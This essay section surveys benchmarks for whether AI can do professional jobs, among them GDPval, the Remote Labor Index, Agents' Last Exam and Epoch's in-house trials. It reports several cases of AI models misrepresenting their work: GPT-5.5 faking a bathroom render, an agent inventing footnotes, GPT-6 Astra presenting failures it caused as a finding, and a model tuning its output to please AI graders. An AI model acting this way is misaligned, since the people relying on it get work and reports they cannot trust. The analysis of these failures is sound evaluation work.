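In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test for this in ten areas taken mainly from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, a widely used classification of human mental abilities. The areas are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each is worth 10 points out of 100.

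GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Much of the gain came from mathematics and reasoning. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, which an employee must do to remember on Thursday what a supervisor explained on Monday.

Each of these scores belongs to a single model, so a collection of narrow programs cannot earn them, as it can the OECD's ratings. But because the abilities are weighted equally, a model could score 90 percent and still be unable to remember anything new from one day to the next. The roadmap's count of competencies has the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this condition to amnesia and recommend looking at the separate scores as well as the total. For Nilsson's purposes, the score of zero for storing new memories matters more than the total of 57 percent.

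### Training a machine for a job

An examiner can also test learning by teaching the machine a job. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Ng (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI test" that takes several days. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. A judge designs the work and does not reveal it in advance. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator and then have it take calls, giving feedback along the way. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

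Ng keeps the work secret mainly because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to published benchmarks. The design is also much closer to Nilsson's idea of a teachable system than a fixed set of tasks is. It leaves out physical jobs because everything happens through a computer.

However, one trial covers only one job. If a machine could learn 75 percent of all computer-based jobs, it would have about a 6 percent chance of passing ten trials on randomly chosen jobs. Passing all ten would therefore be good evidence that a machine could learn most such jobs, but would not show that it could learn nearly all of them. Each trial takes days of a judge's time, so even ten would take weeks.

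Passing a job test also doesn't prove that the machine learned anything during it. A language model may have been trained on thousands of call-centre manuals and do well from the first call. To test for learning, a judge could invent a company with unusual refund rules and test the candidate before and after teaching it the rules. Comparing the machine with a person new to the job would also help, since a professional with ten years' experience has had much more training than the test provides.

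A language model can read a manual or a supervisor's corrections as part of its input during a job, and its scaffold can save notes for it to read later. Its parameters, the numbers that developers adjust during training, normally stay the same while it works. After preparing fifty chronologies, a paralegal has a sense of which hospital's records are usually incomplete, but an agent starting its fifty-first has that knowledge only if its notes or input contain it.

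The OECD's experts found no agent in November 2024 that learned incrementally through interaction with the world, which their scale requires for level 4 in knowledge, learning and memory. Newer agents may do better, but GDPval and the Remote Labor Index score each project separately, so they don't measure improvement from one project to the next. A suitable test would give an agent twenty cases from the same office, with corrections after each, and compare its results on the last five with those of an identical agent that had not seen the earlier cases. Because both agents would get the same five cases, any difference would be due to learning rather than easier cases.

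Learning of this kind would also strengthen the cost argument. If feedback from expert reviews raised GPT-5's success rate in the GDPval calculation from 39 to 60 percent, the saving per task would rise from about $54 to about $130. The firm would pay for the reviews whether or not the model learned from them.

### When abilities come apart

All of these methods except Ng's rely on a connection between abilities and jobs that researchers have observed in people. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use such correlations to group skills into abilities. Hernández-Orallo warns that two skills may be correlated in people and still depend on quite different mechanisms. A machine might then have one skill without the other, so testing the first would not show whether it had the second.

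The OECD rated both GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2 for social interaction, but for nearly opposite reasons. GPT-4o had a good social memory and no body, while AIBO had a body and basic perception but was worse at solving social problems. Neither rating would help a hotel decide whether to use one of them at reception. On the problem-solving scale, language models could take in problems stated in everyday language, a level 3 ability, but the kinds of problem they could solve reliably were closer to level 1.

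Adding up ability scores makes this worse. Suppose a receptionist's job depends equally on four abilities, and a machine is excellent at three but cannot tell when a visitor is upset. It scores 75 percent, yet an employer might find its work unacceptable every day. Tolan and colleagues' formula also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A stricter rule would score each occupation by the machine's weakest necessary ability, but then wrongly linking one ability to a task could rule out a whole occupation.

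The list of 14 reduces the problem by separating abilities wherever a machine might have one without the other. It cannot eliminate the problem, because nobody knows in advance which abilities the next machine will have without others. Tolan and colleagues also suspect that job descriptions leave out basic common sense, such as knowing how objects behave when moved. If so, even a perfect score on every listed ability might not be enough.

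Abilities are a fairly weak guide to job performance, even in people. In the hiring research, general cognitive ability predicted performance less well than work samples did. It would be odd to expect ability tests to work better on machines, which differ from people in many ways.

ORQA's and GDPval's rankings of models match closely, which is some evidence to the contrary. Perhaps the abilities of today's language models also rise together, because their developers use similar methods and data. If so, an ability test could at least help an employer choose between models.

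Results for office work seem to conflict. In the OECD's 2026 comparison, AI's abilities are closest to those that administrative jobs require, but the best models did much worse on ORQA's questions for office staff than on those for healthcare practitioners. Both results could be right, since a machine may have the abilities a clerk needs without having memorised the rules a clerk follows. Finding out whether it can do the work requires giving it a clerk's tasks and comparing its results with a clerk's.

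## Comparing single pieces of work with a professional's

In OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, an AI model does a task that a professional has already done, and another professional judges which deliverable (the finished product, such as a report, spreadsheet or 3D model) is better. The estimate that GPT-5 saves about 15 percent of an expert's cost is based on these judgments, so it matters who makes them and on what kind of work.

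### How OpenAI chose the work

Patwardhan and colleagues named the benchmark after US gross domestic product (GDP) because they started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5 percent of it. In each sector they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages. GPT-4o labelled every O\*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60 percent of its work, weighted by their frequency, importance and relevance. Retail trade has only four occupations on the list, so the total is 44. People in these occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

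Some of the 44 occupations are surprising, including registered nurses, pharmacists, private detectives and concierges. The 60 percent rule allows up to 40 percent of an occupation's work to be physical. GDPval doesn't test that part, so it covers a nurse's paperwork but not patient care.

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, and their benchmark covers those and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores only 12 percent on it. Their approach suits someone who wants to follow the most advanced models, but it is worse for Nilsson's question, which also concerns jobs in the omitted industries.

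OpenAI then recruited professionals to write the tasks. They needed at least four years' experience in the occupation and had 14 on average. OpenAI accepted about one applicant in ten. Each professional wrote requests based on work they had done, attached any files needed, and supplied a finished deliverable. At least three people reviewed each task, and the writer revised it after each round of review. The full set has 1,320 tasks, or 30 per occupation. OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and the scores are based on those 220.

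Patwardhan and colleagues put the average GDPval task at seven hours of expert work. Their detailed tables give a higher average for the full set, 8.6 hours, but a few very long tasks raise that figure, the longest of which would take 605 hours. The median is four hours, so a typical task is about half a day's work.

### A procedure for a golf club

Patwardhan and colleagues illustrate the grading with a published task for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club lets new and prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a home there. The concierge has to write a PDF explaining how to enter reservations for these stays, so that the whole team enters them the same way.

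The request comes with two Word files. One lists the steps for making a reservation and the other contains screenshots of the software. The PDF must include every step and tool, use the screenshots, carry the club's branding, and work both in print and on a screen. Because the files already explain how the reservation system works, the model's job is mostly to organise and present the material.

A grader who knows the occupation receives the request, the two Word files and two unlabelled PDFs, one by the model and one by a professional. The grader decides which PDF better fulfils the request, or calls a tie, and writes down the reasons. At the benchmark's launch, each model did every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, so each model received nine verdicts per task.

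Suppose the nine verdicts on the golf club's PDF are four wins for the model, one tie and four losses. The model's win rate is then 44 percent, and its win-or-tie rate is 56 percent. These rates fall on opposite sides of 50 percent even though the model and the professional did equally well, so it matters which one a headline uses. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard reports both.

This grading is expensive. Grading one model takes nine verdicts on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 comparisons, which took over an hour each on average. That is about a year of full-time work for one person, and it costs at least $79,000 at OpenAI's minimum rate of $40 an hour.

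### From 47.6 to 84.9 percent

When OpenAI launched GDPval in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested, winning or tying on 47.6 percent of tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues first described this as just over half of the tasks, then corrected it to just under half in the 2026 version of their paper. In December, OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2, and at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Patwardhan and colleagues reported roughly 74 percent for the top model. Both figures include ties.

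OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, gives higher figures:

| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

The small differences in this table mean little. With 220 tasks, chance alone could move a score of 85 percent by up to about 5 points either way. That may be why the more expensive Pro version of GPT-5.5 scored lower than the standard one. The rise from 47.6 to 84.9 percent in seven months is far too large to be due to chance.

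Counting ties along with wins makes the models look somewhat better. If two equally good professionals tied on 20 percent of tasks, each would have a win-or-tie rate of 60 percent against the other, so parity on this measure is above 50 percent whenever there are ties. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore further from parity than its score suggests. GPT-5.2 was probably past parity, since its rate of 70.9 percent would equal parity only if about 42 percent of the comparisons were ties.

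OpenAI built the benchmark and has reported these scores, which is a reason for some caution, although at launch it reported that a competitor's model had beaten its own. A bigger concern is that the 220 tasks have been public since September 2025, so some of the later gains may come from developers tuning their models to those tasks.

Patwardhan and colleagues found that, at launch, the strongest models came close to parity with professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but in some sectors every model did poorly. Models won most often on tasks of up to two hours and less often as tasks got longer. As with ORQA, there are too few items per occupation to say much about any single occupation.

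### Ratings from another company

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, and its scores are on a different scale. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, models do the 220 public tasks with a web browser and the ability to run commands on a computer. The firm turns blind comparisons between deliverables into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A rating has meaning only relative to other ratings. Under the usual formula, a model rated d points above another should win a share of comparisons equal to

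1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

OpenAI's July announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reported these ratings but no win-or-tie rate. GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,748 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,494. By the formula, Sol should beat GPT-5.5 about 81 percent of the time. This figure isn't comparable to GPT-5.5's own win-or-tie rate of 84.9 percent, which was measured against professionals. Claude Fable 5 led with 1,760 points, practically level with Sol. The ratings alone don't show whether a model's work is as good as a person's.

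Newer models do not always do better on these tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, although it scored higher on the firm's general index. That gap means Astra would win about 44 percent of comparisons with Sol. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1, so it may have scored lower because it put less work into each deliverable.

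### How often graders agree

When two people graded the same deliverable in OpenAI's original study, they agreed 71 percent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues counted half an agreement when only one grader called a tie. Two people tossing coins would agree 50 percent of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and graders made mistakes independently, 71 percent agreement would mean that each grader was right about 82 percent of the time.

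Mistakes like these push win rates towards 50 percent. A model that should win 20 percent of its comparisons would win about 31 percent with graders of this quality. Some disagreements are probably matters of taste rather than mistakes, though, since graders also considered style, structure and appearance.

Averaging many verdicts gives a much steadier score than any single verdict, but it cannot remove a bias that the graders share. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style unchanged, so graders could often have guessed which deliverable came from a model. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. It is unclear whether graders who recognised a model's work judged it more harshly or more kindly.

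### Formatting and serious failures

The scores depended heavily on the type of file. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Claude Opus 4.1 a win rate of 48 percent for PowerPoint files, 46 percent for PDFs and 45 percent for Excel files, but only 14 percent for plain text. GPT-5 did better on plain text, with 22 percent.

Surprisingly, language models do worst at plain text. One explanation is that good design can make up for weaker content in a slide deck but not in a plain paragraph. Claude's particularly strong results on layout and appearance fit this explanation. However, Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the plain-text tasks come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work, so the gap may have little to do with format.

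A separate experiment gives better evidence that presentation matters. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86 percent of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors. The researchers told the model to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring errors fell to 64 percent, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The instructions contained nothing about any particular occupation. A low score can therefore reflect how someone has set up a model as well as what the model can do. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason also raised its win rate, by up to 6 points.

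Graders' written reasons also show that Gemini 2.5 Pro left out a requested deliverable in 7.8 percent of its attempts and Grok 4 in 6 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for Claude and GPT-5. Graders found factual errors in only 2 to 3.5 percent of each model's attempts, though with about an hour for each comparison they could easily have missed some. All the listed failures together add up to less than 15 percent of Claude's attempts, but it lost 52 percent of its comparisons. Most of its losses must have had some other cause, perhaps less detail or weaker judgement.

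Work that loses a comparison may still be usable. The experts who rated the severity of GPT-5's losses found most of the losing work usable, and in 23 percent of cases they thought the model's version was better. Nilsson asked whether machines could do a job acceptably. GDPval's scores are too strict for that question, because a model can lose every comparison to a professional with 14 years' experience and still do acceptable work. They can also be too lenient, since a model that wins 85 percent of the time might give dangerous advice in the rest.

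### What a score of 50 percent means

A score of 50 percent means that graders judged the model's work as good as or better than the professional's in half of the comparisons, not that the model can do half the job. Suppose the concierge in Hawaii works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them on documents and 30 with guests. Two models each write ten of the documents, and for each model, graders prefer its version in five cases and the concierge's in the other five, with no ties. Both models have a win-or-tie rate of 50 percent, but the comparison covers only the documents and none of the work with guests.

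The first model writes as well as the concierge every time, so the graders' preferences depend on small details. It could take over all 10 hours of document work, or 25 percent of the week. The second model writes five excellent documents and five useless ones. It could take over about 5 hours, or 12.5 percent of the week, but only if someone could tell which documents to trust. Both models score 50 percent, which means that each model's work was as good as the concierge's on average over these ten documents. The score does not measure the 30 hours of work with guests.

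Even a model that won all ten comparisons could take over at most a quarter of this concierge's week. The example also assumes that the ten documents are typical of the rest. The 220 public tasks involve 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks listed for GDPval's occupations, or 14 percent, so most of what people in these occupations do isn't in the sample.

### Tidy tasks and untidy jobs

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), Anson Ho argues that scores like these are weak evidence of when AI will be able to take over a job. Ho calls GDPval the benchmark one would most expect to give early warning of automation, but models reached parity with the experts within months, and the economic effects of AI remained small. Ho blames the way researchers build benchmarks. They need tests they can run quickly and often, which limits them to "clean" tasks with a definite end, while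 real work is messier.

Ho also thinks people underestimate how much else a job involves. If AI learns to prepare good questions for a podcast, the host still has to follow the guest's answers and ask good questions in response. That becomes the difficult part of the job, and people often don't notice the next difficult part until they reach it. Forecasts that reduce a job to one task therefore tend to predict automation too early. Ho instead gave AI three tasks from Ho's own job and checked whether the results were good enough to use.

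The small economic effects are the weakest part of this argument. Ho wrote roughly two months after GPT-5.2 came out. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and other technologies often took years or decades to spread, which is why they chose to measure ability directly. We would expect slow adoption whether or not GDPval's scores measure ability well. The need for quick, automatic testing doesn't explain GDPval's tidy tasks very well either, since human experts spend more than an hour on each comparison.

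Ho's criticism of the tasks themselves is better supported, including by OpenAI's own research. Graders considered 89 percent of the public tasks well specified. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

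Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. GDPval leaves out physical work and tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or communication with other people. The model gets one request and delivers one result, and it cannot ask questions or respond to feedback. The researchers call the benchmark a limited first version and say its results should not be used to justify hiring or firing decisions. They plan to add more interactive tasks.

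On this evidence, GDPval is a good test of whether a model can produce a professional document from clear instructions. By April 2026, the best models could usually do this. The disagreement with Ho is mostly about how much of a job consists of writing such documents, and more comparisons of the same kind will not settle it.

### Scoring against a list

Other benchmarks for professional work replace the comparison with a list of criteria. In Mercor's APEX, short for AI Productivity Index, experts in fields such as law and investment banking write the tasks and the criteria for a good answer. Graders can then see exactly what an answer lacks. But an answer gets no credit for good qualities that the expert did not think of, and nobody knows how professionals would have scored unless they do the same tasks.

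*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) presents BusinessCaseBench, a set of 615 questions on 238 business school cases. One task is to advise on whether a hospital should promote an excellent doctor who does not fit its collaborative culture, and another is to value a luxury carmaker. An AI model marks the answers using criteria drawn from the solutions written for instructors. As a check, three people wrote their own criteria for some of the questions and graded the answers without seeing the automatic scores.

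The results depend greatly on how the points are added up:

| Model | Average share of criteria met | Questions with every criterion met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.6% | 32.0% |

The stricter measure may be too strict for questions of judgement, where a good answer doesn't have to mention everything the instructor thought of. The more generous measure can hide a serious omission, like the missing deadline in the paralegal's chronology. Patel and colleagues recommend treating the models' answers as drafts. All three models failed the same question less than 7 percent of the time, so another model could often have supplied what the first one left out.

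## Testing whole projects and an employer's own tasks

A client who hires a freelancer usually pays for a finished project, such as an animated advertisement with a soundtrack, rather than a single document. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on such projects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 550 past projects from 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and discarded those that were incomplete, unprofessional or impossible to reproduce. The freelancers' prices for the remaining 240 total about $144,000.

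Each project includes the client's brief, the necessary files, the freelancer's deliverable, and the time and price the freelancer reported. Scale Labs reports that the median project took 11.5 hours of human work, nearly three times the median for GDPval. Some projects took far longer, which raises the average to 28.9 hours.

The designers left out physical work, projects that require direct contact with the client, such as tutoring, and projects whose results take a long time to judge, such as raising a website's search ranking. The 240 projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, so even an AI with a perfect score would be untested on much freelance work.

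### What a reasonable client would accept

For each project, three graders each compare the agent's deliverable with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether the agent's work passes. It passes if it satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

This rule defines Nilsson's "acceptably", but it requires work to be both acceptable to a client and as good as a professional's. A client with $30 to spend on a logo might happily accept one that is a little worse than a professional's, but that logo would fail under the rule.

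Scale Labs reports that graders agreed 94.4 percent of the time on the RLI, compared with 71 percent for GDPval. The comparison makes the RLI look better than it should, because graders rejected nearly everything when the benchmark came out. Two graders who each accepted 2.5 percent of projects at random would agree 95 percent of the time, but only 73 percent of the time if they each accepted 16 percent. Repeating the measurement on recent models would therefore be a much better test of whether graders agree about borderline work.

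### From 2.5 to 15.8 percent

Mazeika and colleagues reported that the best agent at launch in October 2025 had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. The table converts this and some later rates into numbers of projects.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (at launch) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
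| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The Center for AI Safety published the last three results in July 2026. It first gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1 percent, based on 218 projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the US government restricted access to the model before evaluators could test it on the other 22. Failing all 22 would have lowered Fable 5's rate to 14.6 percent. The revised figure of 15.8 percent corresponds to 38 of 240 projects, which suggests that Fable 5 later passed three of the remaining 22.

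So few projects succeeded that the five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be chance. Fable 5's lead of 18 projects over Opus 4.8 is much harder to explain by chance, but Fable 5 also had three times the budget.

The testing conditions changed too. In 2025, agents worked either from a command line or by controlling a screen with mouse and keyboard, and could spend up to $30 per project. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety used Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and gave them the ability to operate graphical programs. Each agent had a Linux computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics processor when it needed one. The spending cap rose to $50, or $150 for Fable 5.

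The center also added a second agent as a critic. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief, and the first agent revises until the critic approves the work or the money runs out. The center found this useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

The leaderboard has no result for an older model under the new conditions, so there is no way to tell how much of the rise came from better models. This matters a lot for measuring how fast models are improving, but hardly matters to a client deciding whether to use an agent today, since the client can use the better tools too.

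Newer models do not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro passed only 1.25 percent of projects, fewer than several older systems. The RLI results do not yet cover the strongest models of late 2026. The newest Anthropic model on Scale Labs' leaderboard is still Fable 5, and the leaderboard has no results for GPT-6 Astra.

### A ring and a bathroom

In one project, the client had an engagement ring with a rectangular, emerald-cut stone and wanted to see it with a marquise-cut stone, which is a pointed oval. The freelancer had to use a photograph and a table of measurements to produce a new 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold.

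Fable 5 came close, with a ring that looked much better than those from earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded, and the center considers the result unprofessional. A customer glancing at the picture might miss the crude prongs, but a jeweller making the ring from the 3D model would probably notice them.

Another client supplied a scanned property plan, site photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts, and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it had made it with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. The picture would be of little use to a builder because it isn't tied to the room's real dimensions.

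Failures like this were common at launch too. Scale Labs found poor quality in 45.6 percent of the failed projects, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7 percent, and corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files in 17.6 percent. In 14.8 percent, the parts did not match, as when a house's design changed from one view to the next. A project could have more than one fault. Mismatches are a particular problem for whole projects, because an agent can make each picture well and still produce a set that no client could use.

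### AI models as graders

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to see whether it could replace human graders. The judge is an agent that opens both deliverables in real applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The center calibrated the judge on four earlier agents by adjusting a single threshold until it accepted about 3.3 percent of their work, which was their combined automation rate under human grading.

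The judge then graded two models it had never seen:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The calibration made the judge's totals match people's for the earlier agents, but the judge could still have accepted different projects than people did. If it accepts eight bad projects and rejects eight good ones, its total is still exactly right. These mistakes become visible only when the judge grades something new.

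The center's explanation is that judging a project takes the same skills as doing it. To discover that GPT-5.5 had faked its bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D project and examine the geometry, and agents are worst at operating professional software. This seems right, but it does not fully explain why the overestimate appeared with the newest models. The critic may be part of the reason, because an agent that revises its work until an AI critic accepts it will tend to leave the faults that AI reviewers miss, and an AI judge is likely to miss them too.

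Developers who train models with AI graders could create a similar problem. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, but it is a reason to recheck AI graders against human graders whenever a new model comes out.

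The judge was much better at ranking. It ranked the models in close to the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and placed both new models well above the older ones. It could therefore help a developer check whether a new version is better than the last one, but a client who wants to know how many projects an agent can finish still needs people to judge the work.

The gap was smaller on GDPval, where OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. OpenAI does not consider the grader a full substitute for experts. Most GDPval deliverables are documents that a model can read directly, so the grader rarely needs to operate difficult software.

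### Work that a program can check

Another way to avoid paying human graders is to choose only projects that an ordinary program can check. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this. It was published in June by a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, who worked with more than 250 experts to assemble 1,490 tasks in 55 subfields. Of those tasks, 323 were still waiting for a final quality check. To choose the subfields, the team grouped O\*NET occupations that use similar software and dropped fields with little digital work.

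The experts submitted projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. Engineers set up each project on a virtual computer and wrote a program to score the result. Only about a tenth of the tasks are public, which makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the rest.

Many of the scoring programs first check a condition that the work must meet to get any credit. In a task to write instructions for a machine that cuts metal parts, for example, the score is zero if the cutting tool would crash into anything. Otherwise, the score depends on how closely the finished part matches the expert's. A few tasks need an AI model to judge pictures or video, but it only answers narrow yes-or-no questions.

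Automatic scoring restricts the kind of work the test can include. Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as a task they would reject, because no program could check the result. They would accept rebuilding an existing game, because a program can make the same moves in both versions and compare the results. But rebuilding a game is a different job from designing one. Ho's complaint that researchers choose clean tasks because they are easy to score applies more to this benchmark than to GDPval.

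Sun and colleagues divided the public tasks into three overlapping tiers. The table shows two of the leading combinations of model and scaffold. The average score includes partial credit, while a full pass requires full marks.

| Tier | Tasks | GPT-5.5: average score | GPT-5.5: full passes | Fable 5: average score | Fable 5: full passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 64.7% | 38.1% | 63.4% | 34.3% |
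| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 36.0% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 20.9% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 11.2% | 0% | 5.2% | 0% |

On the hardest tier, four other combinations each passed one task and the rest passed none, for an average below 1 percent. Sun and colleagues describe this tier as the tasks on which most agents score zero, so the pass rate across all the public tasks is more informative. GPT-5.5 in Codex had the highest rate, at 24 percent, and Fable 5 in Claude Code had a rate of 22 percent.

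On the RLI, Fable 5 passed two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5. Even tests of whole projects can therefore rank the same models differently, and a client should prefer the test whose projects most resemble their own.

The scaffold also mattered. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2 percent of the tasks in Claude Code but 20.4 percent in Cursor, another coding agent. Spending more did not reliably help. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, also passed 20.4 percent, and its runs on the three tiers cost about $87 in total, compared with about $2,400 for Fable 5.

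Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and found that in about three quarters of them, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach. About a third of the public tasks call mainly for a graphical program, but agents rarely used one and usually wrote a script instead. The researchers think agents fall back on general programming because they lack an engineer's knowledge of which program the profession uses for a job and why. Sun told The College Fix that agents also struggle to change methods when something fails.

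Scores have risen since June. In the Snorkel AI results from the earlier comparison of token use, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4 percent of the tasks in version 1.1 of this benchmark. That version has 122 tasks, fewer than the June set, so some of the increase may come from the change in tasks.

The newest results use partial credit. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 and 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2's score covers only 113 tasks, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model did some of the work. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead probably doesn't depend on this exclusion. Even with full marks on all nine, Fable 5.2 would have closed the gap only if it had averaged about 25 percent or less on the other tasks, and its predecessor's results in June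 make such a low average unlikely.

### Ho's three tasks

An employer can also test an agent on tasks from its own business instead of using a benchmark. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI spent 30 minutes to an hour on each of three of the organisation's tasks, trying to get AI to produce usable work.

| Task | What happened | When Ho gave AI an even chance of succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | The site worked, but its predictions were wrong and features were missing | Around late 2027 |
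| Write a newsletter article from supplied survey data | Ho preferred to start again from scratch | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move an article from Google Docs to two websites | The main text reached one site, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

In the website task, Claude Code produced a page with working controls and graphs, but its figures for economic growth were far below those of the real model. Someone who didn't know the model could easily have missed the error and published the page.

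For the article, Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 the data and earlier articles to show the newsletter's style. The first draft had no graphs and left out some survey questions. Ho then made about forty comments in two rounds, as colleagues do with a human draft. Claude added the graphs, but the draft still had stiff writing, inaccuracies and unexplained terms. No single fault was serious, but fixing them all would have taken longer than writing a new article.

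Moving an article takes Ho about two hours of tedious work and was the hardest task for the agents. Claude could not copy the whole text at once and began reading the document one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. The harm from sending it by mistake would far outweigh the two hours the agent was supposed to save, and a test that scores only the finished file would not count it.

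These are one person's judgments of three tasks, which Ho chose because they should be difficult for AI. Ho also knew which work came from a machine. But nobody is better placed to decide whether Ho would use the result, and that decision determines whether an employer hands over a task.

### Eleven tasks for a new hire

In October, Epoch AI extended the experiment to six models and 11 tasks, which covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and planning research. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that each model got roughly the context a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

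Epoch scored the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100 percent means Epoch could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. When Epoch asked for a graphic and supplied many examples of its style, Fable 5.1 crammed so much into the chart that the main point was hard to see. An Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart for the same task.

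GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a small experiment on other AI models. It limited the length of their output so tightly that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone could correct a typing error in the report in seconds, but to correct this mistake they would have to notice that the conclusion is false, rerun the experiment and rewrite the report. Each fault might count as one missed requirement, so an agent that meets 65 percent of the requirements can have done much less than 65 percent of the work.

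Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If all the tasks counted equally and Fable 5.1 had scored 100 percent on this one, including it would have raised the average to about 68 percent. Removing tasks that models already do well keeps the test useful for comparing new models, but the average could then stay at 65 percent while Epoch automates more of its work.

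In the November results, Hong still found that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee, although they included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Epoch is a small research organisation with demanding standards, so a company with more routine work might find more tasks it could hand over to AI.

### Why the scores differ so much from GDPval's

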